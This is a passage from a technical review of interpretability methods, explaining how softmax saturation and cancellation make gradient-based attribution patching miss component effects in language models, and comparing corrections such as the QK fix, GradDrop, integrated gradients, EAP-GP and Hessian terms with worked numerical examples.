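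$$p_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_l |e^{s_l} - 1|}$$

Softpick's sink rate was 0% in models of 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, though the larger model performed worse than its softmax counterpart. If every score in a row is negative, all the weights are zero and so is the Jacobian. For example, if three tokens each have a score of −1 and a patch raises the score of one of them, A, to 2, A's weight jumps from 0 to 0.83. If A contributes 2 to the metric per unit of weight, the metric rises by 1.67, but the linear estimate of the change is zero.

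Zuhri and colleagues show a softpick head that switches off completely on one text and attends to specific tokens on two others. At the end of training, 20.9% of heads in the larger model had almost no output on at least 95% of tokens. Zuhri and colleagues say the attention maps are easier to read, but when a head is off throughout a text, the gradient from that text carries no information about what would switch the head on.

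*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an output gate acts after the softmax and leaves its normalisation unchanged. If the gate has value $G$, the score gradient becomes $G\,p_j(c_j - \bar c)$. Replacing only the query or a key leaves the gate at its clean value, so $G$ scales the exact effect and the estimate equally, and the estimate's relative error still depends on the attention pattern. A model that turns heads off by closing their gates, rather than by attending to a sink, may have less saturated patterns, which would improve the estimates for its queries and keys.

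Earlier components can change the gate as well as the scores, and the gate adds its own nonlinearity. It is a sigmoid with slope $G(1-G)$, so it is saturated when nearly closed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that the gate also weakens the gradients that reach values through the sink. Suppose a patch to an earlier MLP layer raises A's score by 6 in the three-token head and opens the head's gate from 0.1 to 0.9. The metric rises by 1.54. The linear estimate is 0.028, because it adds the effect of the score change with the gate almost closed to the effect of the gate change with the old attention pattern. This is too low by a factor of more than 50, compared with nearly ten for the ungated head.

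A closed gate can also make the query look unimportant under exact patching, because the gate still suppresses the output of the new attention pattern. In a gated model, researchers therefore need to treat the gate as a component and patch it together with the query.

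## Experiments comparing gradient estimates with exact patching of queries and keys

The training studies did not establish how well a gradient estimate predicts an exact patch in a full-sized model. Kramár and colleagues measured this in ordinary softmax models, and describe their work as the first systematic study of attribution patching and its alternatives. They used exact patching to find the components with the largest effects, then checked where those components ranked by estimated effect.

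### The models, the prompts and the measure

The study covers four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. In the attention experiments, each head had four components at each token position: its query, its key, its value, and its output before multiplication by $W_O$. Kramár and colleagues included the output because patching a query that is identical in the two prompts does nothing, even if the head matters. In separate experiments, each MLP neuron at each position was a component.

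Besides the Barcelona and Beijing pair, the experiments used the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should continue with "Jessica". In the paired noise prompt, Ashley gives the drink, and the right continuation is "Michael". A third pair consists of two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Both texts in each pair begin with BOS.

The experiments also used two larger sets, one with 120 pairs built from six names and one with 100 pairs in which the answer is "a" or "an". For these sets, each component's effect is the average of its absolute effects across pairs, because a component can raise the metric on one pair and lower it on another.

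They used negative log probability as the metric. The difference between two logits would have been easier for a linear method to estimate, since it is linear in the model's final outputs, but it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. In a smaller comparison, the choice of metric had little effect on the rankings.

A method's score is the number of forward passes it takes to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects. This includes the compute used for the estimates, plus one exact patch per component, in descending order of estimated effect, until all $K$ are found. The measure penalizes false negatives heavily. If the component with the fifth-largest true effect ranks 40,000th in the estimated order, finding the top four might take ten patches, but finding the top five takes 40,000.

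Plain attribution patching did better by this measure than every alternative that did not use gradients. One patched components one at a time in random order. Another patched random subsets and inferred each component's effect from the averages. Two more patched fixed blocks of components and then searched inside the blocks with the largest effects.

### Where the estimate misses

For Pythia-12B on the city prompts, Kramár and colleagues plotted each attention component's true rank against its estimated rank. Many components with large effects had low estimated ranks, and most of the pronounced errors were for keys and queries. The plot's colours show the largest change that patching each query or key made to any attention weight. For many of the missed components, this change was substantial.

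The colours alone are weak evidence of saturation because they show how far the attention moved but not where it started. A weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7 also changes a lot, but without causing a large error in a linear estimate. There is better evidence from Kramár and colleagues, who recomputed the softmax exactly and left the rest of the linear estimate alone. Most of the false negatives on this prompt pair then disappeared, so the softmax was the main source of the missed effects.

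Even so, the clean attention patterns may not have been nearly one-hot. A head that splits its weight between two tokens is also almost insensitive to the score of a third token with near-zero weight, and recomputing the softmax corrects the gradient estimate in that case too. The plot also doesn't show whether the missed heads were attending mostly to BOS.

### Recomputing the softmax

The correction, which Kramár and colleagues call the QK fix, computes exactly how the patch changes the attention weights. It uses gradients only to estimate how that change affects later computation.

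For a query, the procedure starts with a run on the noise prompt that stores the noise queries. A forward and backward pass on the clean prompt then supplies the clean keys, the attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the weight gradients $c_{ij}$. At each position $i$, the noise query meets the clean keys, and a softmax over the resulting scores gives new weights $a'_{ij}$. The estimate is the change in each weight times its weight gradient, added up over the tokens:

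$$\hat I_{\text{fix}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\, c_{ij}$$

In the three-token head, the noise query that lowers the BOS score by 2 and raises A's by 4 changes the attention weights to about 0.139 for BOS, 0.856 for A and 0.005 for B. BOS contributes nothing to the metric, and B's weight barely changes. A's weight rises by 0.841 and has a gradient of 2, so the estimate is 1.68. This matches the exact effect, whereas ordinary attribution patching gives 0.17.

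A key takes part in every later row, so its estimate has to add up the changes in all of them. Write $a^{(t)}_{ij}$ for the weights after the patch replaces the key at position $t$:

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}}(k_t) = \sum_{i \ge t} \sum_{j \le i} \left(a^{(t)}_{ij} - a_{ij}\right) c_{ij}$$

Done directly, this is slow. In a text of $T$ tokens there are $T$ keys to patch, each affects up to $T$ rows, and each row has up to $T$ weights, so the work grows as $T^3$. A property of the softmax removes one of these factors. When a single score changes, the other tokens keep their proportions to one another, because all of them lose or gain weight by the same factor. The whole change in a row therefore follows from the new weight of the patched token, and the inner sum becomes

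$$\frac{a^{(t)}_{it} - a_{it}}{1 - a_{it}}\,(c_{it} - \bar c_i)$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the weighted mean contribution in that row, which needs computing only once. The new weight $a^{(t)}_{it}$ comes from the logistic formula. Each pair of a key and a query now takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, and the total grows as $T^2$, like attention itself.

Like the score gradient, this expression contains the factor $c_j - \bar c$. Ordinary attribution patching multiplies this factor by the token's starting weight times the increase in its score. The corrected estimate multiplies it by the exact increase in the token's weight divided by one minus its starting weight. In the three-token head, $c_A - \bar c$ is 1.975. If a new key raises A's score by 6, the ordinary multiplier is $0.015 \times 6 = 0.09$ and the estimate is 0.18. The corrected multiplier is $(0.860 - 0.015)/0.985 = 0.858$, which gives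 the exact value, 1.69. For very small changes in score, the two multipliers are nearly equal.

In a saturated head, an attention weight can round to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, which makes the denominator $1 - a_{it}$ zero. The published algorithm avoids this by working with log odds and computing the top token's log odds directly from how far its score exceeds the other tokens' scores.

Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, because the query and key corrections each need about one extra attention calculation and no MLP computation. Ordinary attribution patching takes about four forward passes of computation, so the corrected version takes less than six.

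### Where the correction stops

The corrected estimate is exact in the three-token head because the metric there is a linear function of the attention weights. In a real model, later layers respond nonlinearly to the head's output, and the gradients with respect to the attention weights describe that response only near the clean prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared ranks and not magnitudes, so it is unknown how close the corrected magnitudes are to the true ones. Ranks are enough if the estimates are only used to choose candidates for exact patching, but a researcher who wants to report the estimates as effects needs accurate magnitudes.

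The correction also applies only to the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. If that head's output acts through the query of a second saturated head, the gradients with respect to the first head's attention weights are also close to zero. In the earlier example of two saturated heads in a row, where each multiplied the gradient by 0.02, the correction removes the first factor but leaves the second.

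Correcting the estimates for queries doesn't improve the estimates for components in earlier layers. If patching an MLP layer turns a later head's clean query into the noise query, the MLP affects the metric exactly as much as the query does, but the MLP's estimate still uses the ordinary gradient.

| Patch in the three-token head | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with the QK fix | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
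| Key that raises A's score by 6 | 0.18 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Noise query | 0.17 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Earlier MLP that produces the noise query | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.68 |

The last row assumes that the MLP acts only through this query and that normalisation does not change. This situation is common in circuit research, which often aims to find the early components that determine where a later head attends. With the QK fix, the head's query would rank near the top of the list and the MLP that controls it near the bottom.

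Attribution patching on edges can avoid this problem. An edge is the direct connection from one component to another, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found circuits by applying the linear estimate to edges. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues show how to add the softmax correction. For each earlier component and each later query, they compute how much the component's patch would change that query through the residual stream, then recompute the softmax with the changed query. This would give an estimate of 1.68 for the MLP's edge into the query.

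This version takes much more computation, because the softmax must be recomputed for every pair of components. For edges into queries and keys, the main part of the computation grows by a factor of up to $(T+1)/2$, or about 50 for a prompt of 100 tokens. On longer prompts, doing the calculation in a different order keeps the factor close to the dimension of the keys. Kramár and colleagues report how much computation this version needs but do not test its accuracy. It also corrects only one edge at a time, so it would still underestimate an effect that passes through several saturated heads.

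Their main results all place noise activations in the clean run. When they reversed the direction on the name prompts, placing clean activations in the noise run, the corrected estimates did notably worse, and they have no satisfactory explanation for this. For queries and keys, saturation in the patched head's own softmax is unlikely to be the cause, because the correction recomputes that softmax in either direction.

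### Cancellation, a separate failure

Some false negatives come from the cancellation described earlier. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, a small error in estimating either one can bring the estimated total close to zero. This doesn't require a flat region, because the gradients along both paths can be large.

For this problem, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ with layer $\ell$ dropped, and the model has $m$ layers, the new estimate is

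$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \left|\hat I_\ell(n)\right|$$

In the earlier example, the direct effect is 1, the true effect is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.01. If the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The result is about 0.053, which is still below the true 0.1 but about five times the original estimate. That may be enough for the component to be checked with exact patching.

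GradDrop cannot fix saturation when a component acts only through the query of a saturated head, because every path still contains that head's small score gradient, whichever other layer is dropped. The softmax correction cannot fix cancellation, because the paths that cancel lie after the attention weights. AtP* combines both corrections.

The evidence for cancellation comes mostly from neurons. In Pythia-12B on the city prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly missed neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation for that neuron must have been between indirect paths.

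GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. It helps less over many prompt pairs, because paths whose effects cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For attention components, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both GradDrop and the softmax correction on a single pair, but only the softmax correction over many pairs. For neurons over many pairs, they recommend plain attribution patching.

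### Bounding the effects that remain hidden

Both corrections can still miss important components. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components, where each component has a small probability, such as 1% or 3%, of being included. They then compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. The difference is an unbiased estimate of that component's effect if the effects of different components add up, and computing it requires no gradients.

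They then apply a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with unequal variances, to all components outside the top of the AtP* list. This gives an upper bound on the effect of any of these components at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. More samples lower the bound. With the top 1,024 components set aside, the bound on one prompt pair fell fairly early to the true size of the largest effect that AtP* had missed. On a set of many pairs with no large missed effect, it kept falling as samples accumulated.

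The bound assumes that effects add up, so interactions between components bias the comparison. In a model with pairwise interactions, the bias for a component equals the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions, so smaller subsets reduce it. But small subsets can miss pairs of keys that matter only if both change, as when a head attends equally to two tokens with the same contribution. With an inclusion probability of 1%, a subset that contains one of these keys contains the other only 1% of the time. The test therefore bounds the effect of patching one component and misses the same effects that single patches miss.

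### How often saturation matters

The same study supports both sides of a disagreement about how much this problem matters in practice. Plain attribution patching was already the best of the low-compute methods. It did only somewhat worse on unrelated passages, where the two prompts differ almost everywhere, than on prompts chosen for a clean circuit. When Kramár and colleagues required finding only 90% of the most important components instead of all of them, the results showed that the effects AtP* still missed belonged to a small minority of components.

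That minority remained after both corrections. Without them, the gradient estimates missed many components on the city prompts, concentrated among the queries and keys. Researchers can probably ignore saturation if they want a rough map of the neurons behind a behaviour, but not if they want to know why a head attends where it does, because a query or key acts only through the softmax.

Some interpretability researchers report that gradient attributions nearly match the effects of ablating components one at a time, especially when they average the gradients along a path. Sceptics answer that a saturated softmax predictably makes the estimate inaccurate, but some concede that they don't know how often this happens in current language models.

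Agreement with ablation is a limited test of a gradient estimate, because both can miss a head that attends mostly to BOS. Agreement between methods also isn't evidence about saturated heads when the model has no softmax attention. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), attribution patching on edges singles out layer 39, as do the paper's other experiments, but Mamba carries information between positions with a recurrence instead of softmax attention.

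The effect of an error in a gradient estimate also depends on how the estimate is used. In attribution patching, researchers check the highest-ranked results with exact patches. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, has used attribution within the method itself. According to the interpretability company Goodfire, the first version used gradients to identify which parts matter on a given input, so an attribution error could change the decomposition. In presenting a newer version, Goodfire describes decomposition methods based on ablation as promising. That change is consistent with concerns about gradients, but it doesn't show that saturation was the reason.

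Tanyel and Ayvaz made the broadest measurement of how much of a patch's effect runs through attention weights. In their six small models, 90% of the whole-vector effect remained with attention weights frozen. If the same share remains in larger models and on other tasks, an estimate that missed every redirection of attention would still get most of the summed effect right.

### Opening a closed head

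Researchers often train a method to find the part of a residual-stream vector that carries a concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a direction such that copying only the component along it from one run to another makes the model give the first run's answer. In some published results, copying this learned part changes the output more than copying the whole vector does. Tanyel and Ayvaz mainly asked whether the excess comes from the network or from the training objective.

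They compared the two patches at 18,221 combinations of layer and position, on 78 tasks including subject-verb agreement, sentiment and indirect object identification. Each pair of prompts has two expected answers, and they measured the log odds between them. They divided every effect by the effect of replacing the whole input. With the usual cross-entropy objective, the learned patch had a significantly larger effect than the whole-vector patch at 16,489 of the combinations.

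Much of this excess comes from changes in the attention weights. Freezing them removed 0.58 of the learned patches' summed excess, compared with 0.10 of the whole-vector effect. In one movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole vector at the verb "cherished" after layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the effect of replacing the input. Patching only the learned component moved it by 0.86, but this fell to 0.09 with the attention weights frozen.

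A proposition in the paper explains how a part of a vector can redirect a head that the whole vector leaves alone. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors at the patched position, and let $u$ be the gradient of a later head's score for that position with respect to the vector. To first order, copying the whole vector changes the score by $u \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the component along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(u \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. The largest value this can take is

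$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(u \cdot \Delta + \|u\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

and it occurs when $d$ points halfway between $u$ and $\Delta$.

Suppose the vectors from the two prompts differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the head's score depends only on the component along $u = (0, 1)$. Patching the whole vector leaves the score unchanged, because the second coordinate is the same in both runs. Patching only along the diagonal adds $(0.5, 0.5)$, which raises the score by 0.5, a change that neither prompt would produce without the patch.

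Whether the rise redirects the head depends on its size relative to $\log(1/p)$, roughly the rise needed to bring a position's attention weight from a small value $p$ to one half. By the proposition, with a margin $t$, if the whole-vector patch raises the score by at most $\log(1/p) - t$, the weight stays at or below about $\sigma(-t)$ for small $p$. If the largest learned change is at least $\log(1/p) + t$, some direction brings the weight to at least $\sigma(t)$.

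For token A in the three-token head, $\log(1/p)$ is 4.20. Suppose the head is insensitive to the difference between the prompts, so that $u \cdot \Delta = 0$. Patching along a single direction can then raise A's weight to 0.88 if $\|u\|\,\|\Delta\|$ is at least 12.4, while patching the whole vector leaves it at 0.015. The required $\|u\|\,\|\Delta\|$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, so even a head that gives a position very little weight may attend to it strongly after a moderately large change.

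Tanyel and Ayvaz used gradients taken halfway between the two runs to calculate the largest effect that any single direction should have if the network were linear. At 4,894 combinations, at least one learned direction exceeded this limit, and freezing attention removed 0.85 of the learned effect there. For whole-vector patches, the median estimate from the same gradients was only 1–3% above the exact effect in each model. The linear approximation thus held for the typical difference between prompts and failed most clearly where a patch moved attention to a new position.

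Attribution patching concerns the differences that prompt pairs actually produce, whereas training selected the learned directions for their large effects. Their excess therefore doesn't measure how many natural effects a gradient misses. It does show that heads with almost no weight on a position can still change the answer if something moves their scores far enough. This matters to anyone who uses gradients on one set of prompts to predict the effect of a steering vector or an unusual input.

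The share of the learned effect that runs through attention also varies by task. Freezing removed a median of 57–72% of the effect, depending on the model, for sentences where one word licenses a distant one, as "no" licenses "ever", and 16–26% for subject-verb agreement.

The proposition applies only to the first layer that reads the patched vector, and only to changes small enough that normalisation stays roughly linear. Outside the indirect-object task, attention rose most in that layer for 36–66% of the combinations before the last position, depending on the model, and in a later layer for the rest. A predictor built from the proposition ranked learned effects by how much of each passed through attention no better than simple quantities such as the starting attention weight.

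## Corrections that approximate the same finite change

The QK fix recomputes one softmax exactly and uses a single gradient for everything after it. Several other methods also estimate the effect of an exact patch, using more information than a single gradient at the clean prompt. Some average gradients along a path between the two prompts, some add the curvature at the starting point, and one patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest.

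### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the clean activation with an average over points on the way to the noise activation. For a component $n$ and $m$ sample points, the estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(n) = (n_{\text{noise}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n_{\text{clean}} + \alpha_k (n_{\text{noise}} - n_{\text{clean}})}$$

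where the fractions $\alpha_k$ spread the points evenly between 0 and 1. With enough points, the sum approaches the integral that defines the exact effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the underlying property completeness: the attributions along a path add up to the whole difference between the two outputs.

In the three-token head, a few points are enough to approximate the finite change. Suppose a patch raises A's score by 6, and we split that increase into five equal steps and take the slope of the metric at the midpoint of each.

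| Rise in A's score | A's weight | Slope of the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 1.8 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| 3.0 | 0.234 | 0.360 |
| 4.2 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| 5.4 | 0.771 | 0.354 |

The average slope is 0.284, which gives an estimate of 1.71. The exact change is 1.69, and the single-gradient estimate is 0.18. Most of the change in A's softmax weight occurs over about 4.4 units of score, so steps of 1.2 units are short enough to capture this change.

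Integrating along a separate path for each component takes more computation than patching it exactly, because it needs a forward and a backward pass at every sample point, while an exact patch needs one forward pass. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with ten points each, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each of those heads exactly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients saves computation only if many components share the same path.

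*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, an attribution method for edges. It mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients at every edge's destination. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the edge's clean and noise activations. EAP-IG uses the same five mixtures for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, so it takes about five times as long as computing a single gradient.

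Blending also permits metrics that a single gradient cannot handle, such as the popular Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and normal output distributions. On the clean prompt the two distributions are the same, so the divergence is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. The gradient is generally nonzero on a blended input.

### Why a path through the inputs can miss the transition

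Moving the inputs at a steady rate doesn't move a head's query at a steady rate, because earlier layers process the mixture nonlinearly. Suppose the query in the three-token head keeps its clean value until the mixture is 45% noise, changes steadily to its noise value by 55%, and then stays there. Suppose also that the noise query raises A's score by 6 and changes nothing else.

Mixtures with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% noise then give slopes of 0.030, 0.030, 0.360, 0.241 and 0.241. Their average times 6 is 1.08, well below the exact 1.69. Adding more mixtures doesn't help, since the estimate falls to 0.90 with an unlimited number. The formula weights equal portions of the blend equally, but it should weight each gradient by how far the query moves there. The query stays at one of its two ends for most of the blend, and the slope is low at both.

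Blending the input changes the keys, values and later activations along with the query, so the gradient is averaged over conditions that an activation patch never creates.

EAP-IG can still rank edges better than a single gradient does. For six tasks in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues built circuits from the highest-scoring edges and replaced the activations of all other edges with noise activations. They then measured how much of the model's performance survived, which they call faithfulness. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from single gradients, though circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. The test evaluates whole sets of edges and doesn't compare any edge's estimate with its exact effect, so it can't show whether the improvement came from saturated softmaxes.

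Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that the problem is EAP-IG's straight path. For one edge in GPT-2, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and changed noticeably only in between. They call the stretches where the gradient is near zero saturation regions. They define these regions by a small loss gradient, whatever its cause, so the term covers more than saturated softmaxes.

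Flat stretches of the path waste sample points but don't necessarily bias an integral, because the metric isn't changing there and they should contribute nothing. If A's score rises by 10, the three-token head is saturated at both ends of the path, but five midpoint gradients still give 1.97, which matches the exact change to two decimal places. The error in the earlier example came from the mismatch between the blend and the query.

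EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. The path starts at the clean activation, and each step follows the gradient that brings the model's output closer to its output with the noise activation. The method rescales every step to the same length, so a small gradient doesn't stall the path. It then averages the loss gradients at the points on this path and multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the noise and clean activations.

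After that last multiplication, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to approximate the finite change. The integral along a curved path multiplies each gradient by the movement at that point, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the noise activation. A path chosen to pass through steep regions can therefore overestimate the change. If all five points in the three-token head fell where the slope peaks at 0.50, the estimate for a rise of 6 would be 3.0, although A's contribution can raise the metric by at most 1.975.

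EAP-GP's scores are better read as rankings. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested the method on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, and report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods. They also report that its circuits matched ones researchers had worked out by hand comparably well or better.

### Integrating along the attention scores

A path through the attention scores themselves avoids the uneven crossing. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use such a path to study why a head attends to a particular token. Their method, ACC++, splits the residual-stream vector behind the query into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along directions determined by the head's query and key matrices. Each piece adds a known amount to every score in the row, and these amounts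 sum exactly to the full scores. The same procedure works on the key side.

ACC++ ranks the pieces by integrated gradients of the attention weight. It then removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight drops below a threshold. Suppose one earlier component contributes 6 to the BOS score in the three-token head. A single gradient predicts that removing it would lower the BOS weight by 0.12, but the exact fall is 0.87, from 0.98 to 0.11.

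An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax. On indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right name, ACC++ cut the average circuit from 7,086 edges to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. The revision also changed how the method forms the pieces, so the softmax change doesn't account for the whole reduction. The smaller circuits still pass the method's own test, in which removing the chosen pieces must make the head stop attending to the token.

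Unlike activation patching, ACC++ targets one attention weight instead of the model's answer, and it uses no noise prompt. Applied to a head that attends to BOS, it finds what keeps the attention there, but it doesn't show where the head would attend with a different query or what it would then write. It is useful for saturated heads because it tests removals with the actual softmax, so a wrong ranking can make a circuit larger than necessary but can't make an ineffective removal look effective.

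### Adding the curvature at the start

Zhang and Wang keep the single starting point but add the second term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat I_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives is far too large to compute, but the formula uses only its product with $\delta$, known as a Hessian-vector product (HVP). A program can get this by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction of the patch. The whole calculation takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

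The size of the second term relative to the first gives a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

When the score is near 1, the omitted curvature could be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose running attribution patching on every component, then correcting only those that score above a threshold such as 0.3.

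If a patch raises the score of a token with starting weight $p$ by $D$, and the contributions stay fixed, the softmax formula gives $\tilde R = D\,|1-2p|/2$. When A's score in the three-token head rises by 6, $\tilde R$ is 2.9, which correctly flags the estimate. The correction recovers little, because it gives the same 0.70 as the two-term Taylor series.

The formula also shows two cases where the score is misleading. For a token with almost no weight, any rise above about 0.6 exceeds the threshold of 0.3, even if the head remains far from a switch. For a token with a weight of one half, the score is zero however large the patch, because the logistic curve has no curvature at its steepest point. The score therefore does not detect overestimates for patches that start at this weight.

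On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into $K$ equal parts and recompute both terms at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right]$$

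Here $a_{k-1}$ is the activation after $k-1$ parts. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$. In the table below, the second head is the sharper version of the three-token head, with the BOS score raised by 5.

| Estimate | BOS at 0.98, A's score rises by 6 | BOS at 0.9999, A's score rises by 11 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 0.18 | 0.0023 |
| One gradient and curvature | 0.70 | 0.015 |
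| Five parts with curvature | 1.75 | 1.93 |
| Five midpoint gradients | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Exact | 1.69 | 1.72 |

At the clean prompt, the second-order term shrinks along with the first-order term as the head becomes more saturated, so a single step can't detect an effect hidden by strong saturation. Using several steps can detect it because they take derivatives inside the transition. With several steps, though, the curvature term adds little beyond what extra gradients would provide, at least in this example.

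### What the Hessian study measured

Zhang and Wang tested fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and "greater-than", in which the model must finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The noise prompt swaps a name for IOI. For the other two tasks, it puts a random token in one position, which is a less natural change.

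Their main measure is the average error over the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. All the figures below are for attention-head outputs.

| Model and task | One gradient | One step with curvature | Five steps with curvature | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
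| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for a Taylor series at the starting point to approximate well. A softmax can produce this kind of overshoot. If a token starts with a weight of 0.2 and its score rises by 6, its weight increases by 0.79. The gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of 0.96, and adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 2.69. The study doesn't show whether a softmax caused the error in Pythia.

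Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 is a false negative that the curvature term partly corrects. Its exact effect on IOI is 0.765, which ranks it 7th among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it for correction. The curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected estimate is still only about half the exact effect, but a researcher who patches the top 15 heads would now find this one.

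The rows for factual completion are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang's version of integrated gradients follows one head's activation at a time, so, as they note, it should give the exact effect with enough points. Yet with ten points it leaves errors of 41% and 64%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Error from curvature along the path should shrink as the points get closer together, so part of the measured error may have another source, such as a mismatch between what the gradient method changes and what the exact patch changes. Until someone finds that source, the factual completion rows are weak evidence about curvature.

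The low running time on large models raises a separate question. A Hessian-vector product for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which is more than an exact patch takes. The method saves computation only by handling all components in one product, and Zhang and Wang credit this batching for making models above 8 billion parameters feasible. But the batched correction for component $i$ is

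$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component $j$, whereas patching $i$ alone involves only $H_{ii}$. Zhang and Wang object to shared-path integrated gradients because it mixes in interactions, and the same objection applies here. The interactions can be large. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that the combined interaction curvature of a typical head was 5.8 times its own curvature among 32 heads and 77 times among 1,152. The small errors reported for Llama suggest that interactions did little harm there, perhaps because many of them cancelled.

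### Local or downstream causes

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the downstream network responds, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. This seems to conflict with Kramár and colleagues, who removed most of the false negatives on the city prompts by recomputing a single softmax. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies chose different components.

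Zhang and Wang report component-level errors for head outputs, MLP units and the residual stream, but not for queries or keys. A head's output goes straight into the residual stream, so it has no nonlinearity of its own and any error must arise downstream, which includes the softmaxes of later heads. If a head's output feeds the query of a saturated head two layers later, the flat softmax in that later head makes the gradient miss the effect whether we patch the output or the query. The error counts as downstream when we patch the output and as local when we patch the query.

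For MLP neurons, where the claim could have failed, the study's own numbers point the other way. A neuron applies an activation function to its input. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of that function, $f''(z)$, with the curvature of the whole network's response, and found that the second was 2 to 66 times larger with almost no correlation ($r = 0.04$). Using $f''$ alone to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%. But for a neuron with input $z$ and output $f(z)$, the chain rule gives

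$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial f^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{\partial M}{\partial f}\,f''(z)$$

In the true error, the local curvature is multiplied by the downstream slope $\partial M/\partial f$, which differs greatly between neurons. The tested correction, $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, leaves that slope out, so it would correlate poorly with the true error even if the neuron's own function caused all of it.

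A better test is to compare patching a neuron before and after its activation function. Both patches put the same value into the rest of the network, so their exact effects and downstream responses are identical. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, with 27,393 measurements of each. Most of the error before the function therefore comes from the activation function itself. Consistent with this, the curvature correction cut the error before the function to 15.6% but barely changed the error after it, which was 6.1%.

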